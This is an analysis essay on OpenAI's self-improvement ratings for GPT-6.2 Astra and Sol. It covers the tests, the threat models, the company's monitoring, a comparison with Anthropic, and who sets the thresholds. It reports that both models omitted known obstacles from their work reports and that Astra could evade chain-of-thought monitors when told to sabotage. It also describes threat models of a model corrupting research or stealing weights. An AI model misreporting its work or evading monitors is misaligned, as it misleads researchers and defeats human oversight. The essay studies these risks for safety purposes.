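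OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes five tests of self-improvement. OpenAI assigns the first two to an "initial stage" and the other three to a "secondary stage".

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that does a calculation faster than a reference version on an OpenAI chip, with the same output |
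| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model at a given task, within a budget of time and compute |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Train a model on data from a machine learning competition and predict examples it hasn't seen |

Astra's result on NanoGPT was a large improvement, but in four of the five tests the model tries to raise a score, which is the kind of task AI already does best. The debugging test comes closer to the judgment research requires, because the model has to explain a failure. None of the tests requires the model to decide what is worth studying. OpenAI defines High by how much more its researchers get done with the model's help, and none of the tests measures that either. The company therefore has to judge whether a model that does well on small, well-defined tasks would also be a useful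 colleague. Its experience using the model internally is probably better evidence of that than any of the five scores.

The two models also show that an ordinary coding benchmark reveals little about the rating. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol comes within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, Cognition's coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. If price were the only other consideration, a researcher with a fixed budget could run about five copies of Sol for every copy of Astra and might get more help from them. OpenAI's definition concerns the effect on researchers, which depends on cost and quantity as well as on how capable each copy is. Sol could therefore speed up research more than its lower rating suggests, at least for coding.

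OpenAI describes two main ways a model with these abilities could cause harm. First, it could corrupt research that people later rely on, for example by changing evaluation results, producing unsuitable training data or giving a misleading account of an experiment. Each contribution might look like ordinary work and do no immediate damage, but it could weaken the safety measures of later models. Second, the model could obtain passwords or a model's weights and use them without permission.

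The first danger already has a mild counterpart. When reporting on their work, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to leave out obstacles they knew about. These omissions don't show an intention to sabotage, but they could still lead a researcher to draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment.

OpenAI responded by expanding its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, strengthening the isolation of models during training and testing, and restricting access to less cautious versions of Astra. It is hard to tell how much of this followed from the self-improvement rating, because Astra and Sol were both rated Critical for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards, and OpenAI describes many of the measures as applying to both models.

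Monitoring may also become less reliable as the models improve. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading them in some tests. Testers had mostly instructed the model to hide what it was doing, so the results show that it can evade monitors, not that it tends to. Even so, the improvement in evasion is a concern because OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring and its models are taking on more of the research.

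### Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic use different tests, so a High rating for an OpenAI model doesn't mean that OpenAI has automated more of its research than Anthropic. OpenAI measures the help its researchers get against a 2024 baseline, while Anthropic's main test has been whether the company's progress has doubled. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that AI's contribution was well short of a doubling. In the illustrative calculation above, a company could reach High with an overall speedup of about 1.2, so Anthropic could have passed OpenAI's High threshold while still below its own.

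METR's November study put Anthropic much closer to a doubling. Its central estimate would roughly meet a threshold that counts all acceleration, but not one that counts only AI's contribution. The baseline also matters, because AI was already helping a little in 2025. METR's range is too wide to settle such a close case.

Comparing the two companies properly would require applying one definition to both, with the same baseline and similar access to their internal records. Shared tests of the models would help, but they would not measure how many copies each company runs or how well its staff use them.

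### What reaching Critical would mean

At the Critical threshold, OpenAI's 2025 framework commits the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself and can resume development once it has met it.

The framework has the same rule for cybersecurity, where there is a precedent. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI released the model 16 days later, after confirming the rating and tightening its controls. The company says it encrypted saved versions of the model, monitored every run in which the model could use tools, alerted people who could stop a run, and required alignment tests before internal use. It also paused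 any work that didn't comply until the work met the requirements.

These were substantial measures, and the company lost some work because of the pause. But the episode suggests that Critical self-improvement might also lead to a short interruption and new controls, though many people would read "halt" as something longer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August. OpenAI still used the names High and Critical in November.

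According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, the Critical threshold would be reached too late. If "several months" means seven, the company would make 35 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, or nearly three years, before it met the condition of moving five times as fast. The leading sign, a superhuman research scientist, is supposed to give an earlier warning. The delay matters less if OpenAI can recognize such a system, but the framework includes no test for one.

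It is also unclear what counts as a generation. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. If that step was as large as the one from o1 to o3, which took about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace, OpenAI was progressing nearly twice as fast, but if it was half as large, the company wasn't progressing any faster. OpenAI reports that the new model gained 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost, but nobody can convert those improvements into a fraction of a generation.

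*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a different rule, under which development would stop when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. This rule is more definite, but it isn't yet easy to apply. Two months of work is about 333 hours, roughly 20 times the length at which METR considered its measurements unreliable in May. The choice of tasks would also greatly affect the result, since Greenblatt estimates that AI may already have passed two months on software that is easy to check.

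### Who decides

A company that rates its own model has a conflict of interest, since a higher rating can delay a product or add to its cost. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Fortune (2025) reported that under the 2025 framework OpenAI would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. Experts were divided about the changes, though several praised OpenAI for publishing its policy voluntarily.

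The conflict is especially hard for outsiders to check in the self-improvement category. According to the online critique, this was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card with no external evaluators. Two of the five tests for GPT-6.2 use OpenAI's failed experiments and its own chip, so nobody else can repeat them without the company's help.

There is a reasonable case for letting companies do much of the measuring. Only they have the code, the failed experiments and the staff whose work the AI is supposed to speed up, and some of that information would help competitors or attackers. OpenAI also gave Astra the higher rating when it could have claimed that the evidence was unclear. These points explain why outsiders need the company's cooperation, but they don't justify giving the company the final decision. METR's study at Anthropic shows that outside researchers can examine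 such work from the inside, though Anthropic's redactions show that this access is limited.

Another weakness of ratings tied to a product release is that a company can use a model for research long before the public hears of it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that automated research could produce dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, faster than governments notice them. Officials would then have less time to prepare defences or reach agreements with other countries. Chan and colleagues therefore want developers to report on how they use AI internally. Such reports would be most useful at regular intervals, since a company whose research is accelerating might make its largest gains between two releases.

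Some campaigners want a court to set the limit instead. In November 2026, California nonprofits filed a complaint against seven legal entities belonging to five groups of AI developers. EconoTimes reports that the nonprofits want to stop the development or deployment of more capable systems, and to bar AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems. The scope of that bar would depend largely on what "autonomously" means, since people still supervise even the research that Anthropic rates as led by Claude.
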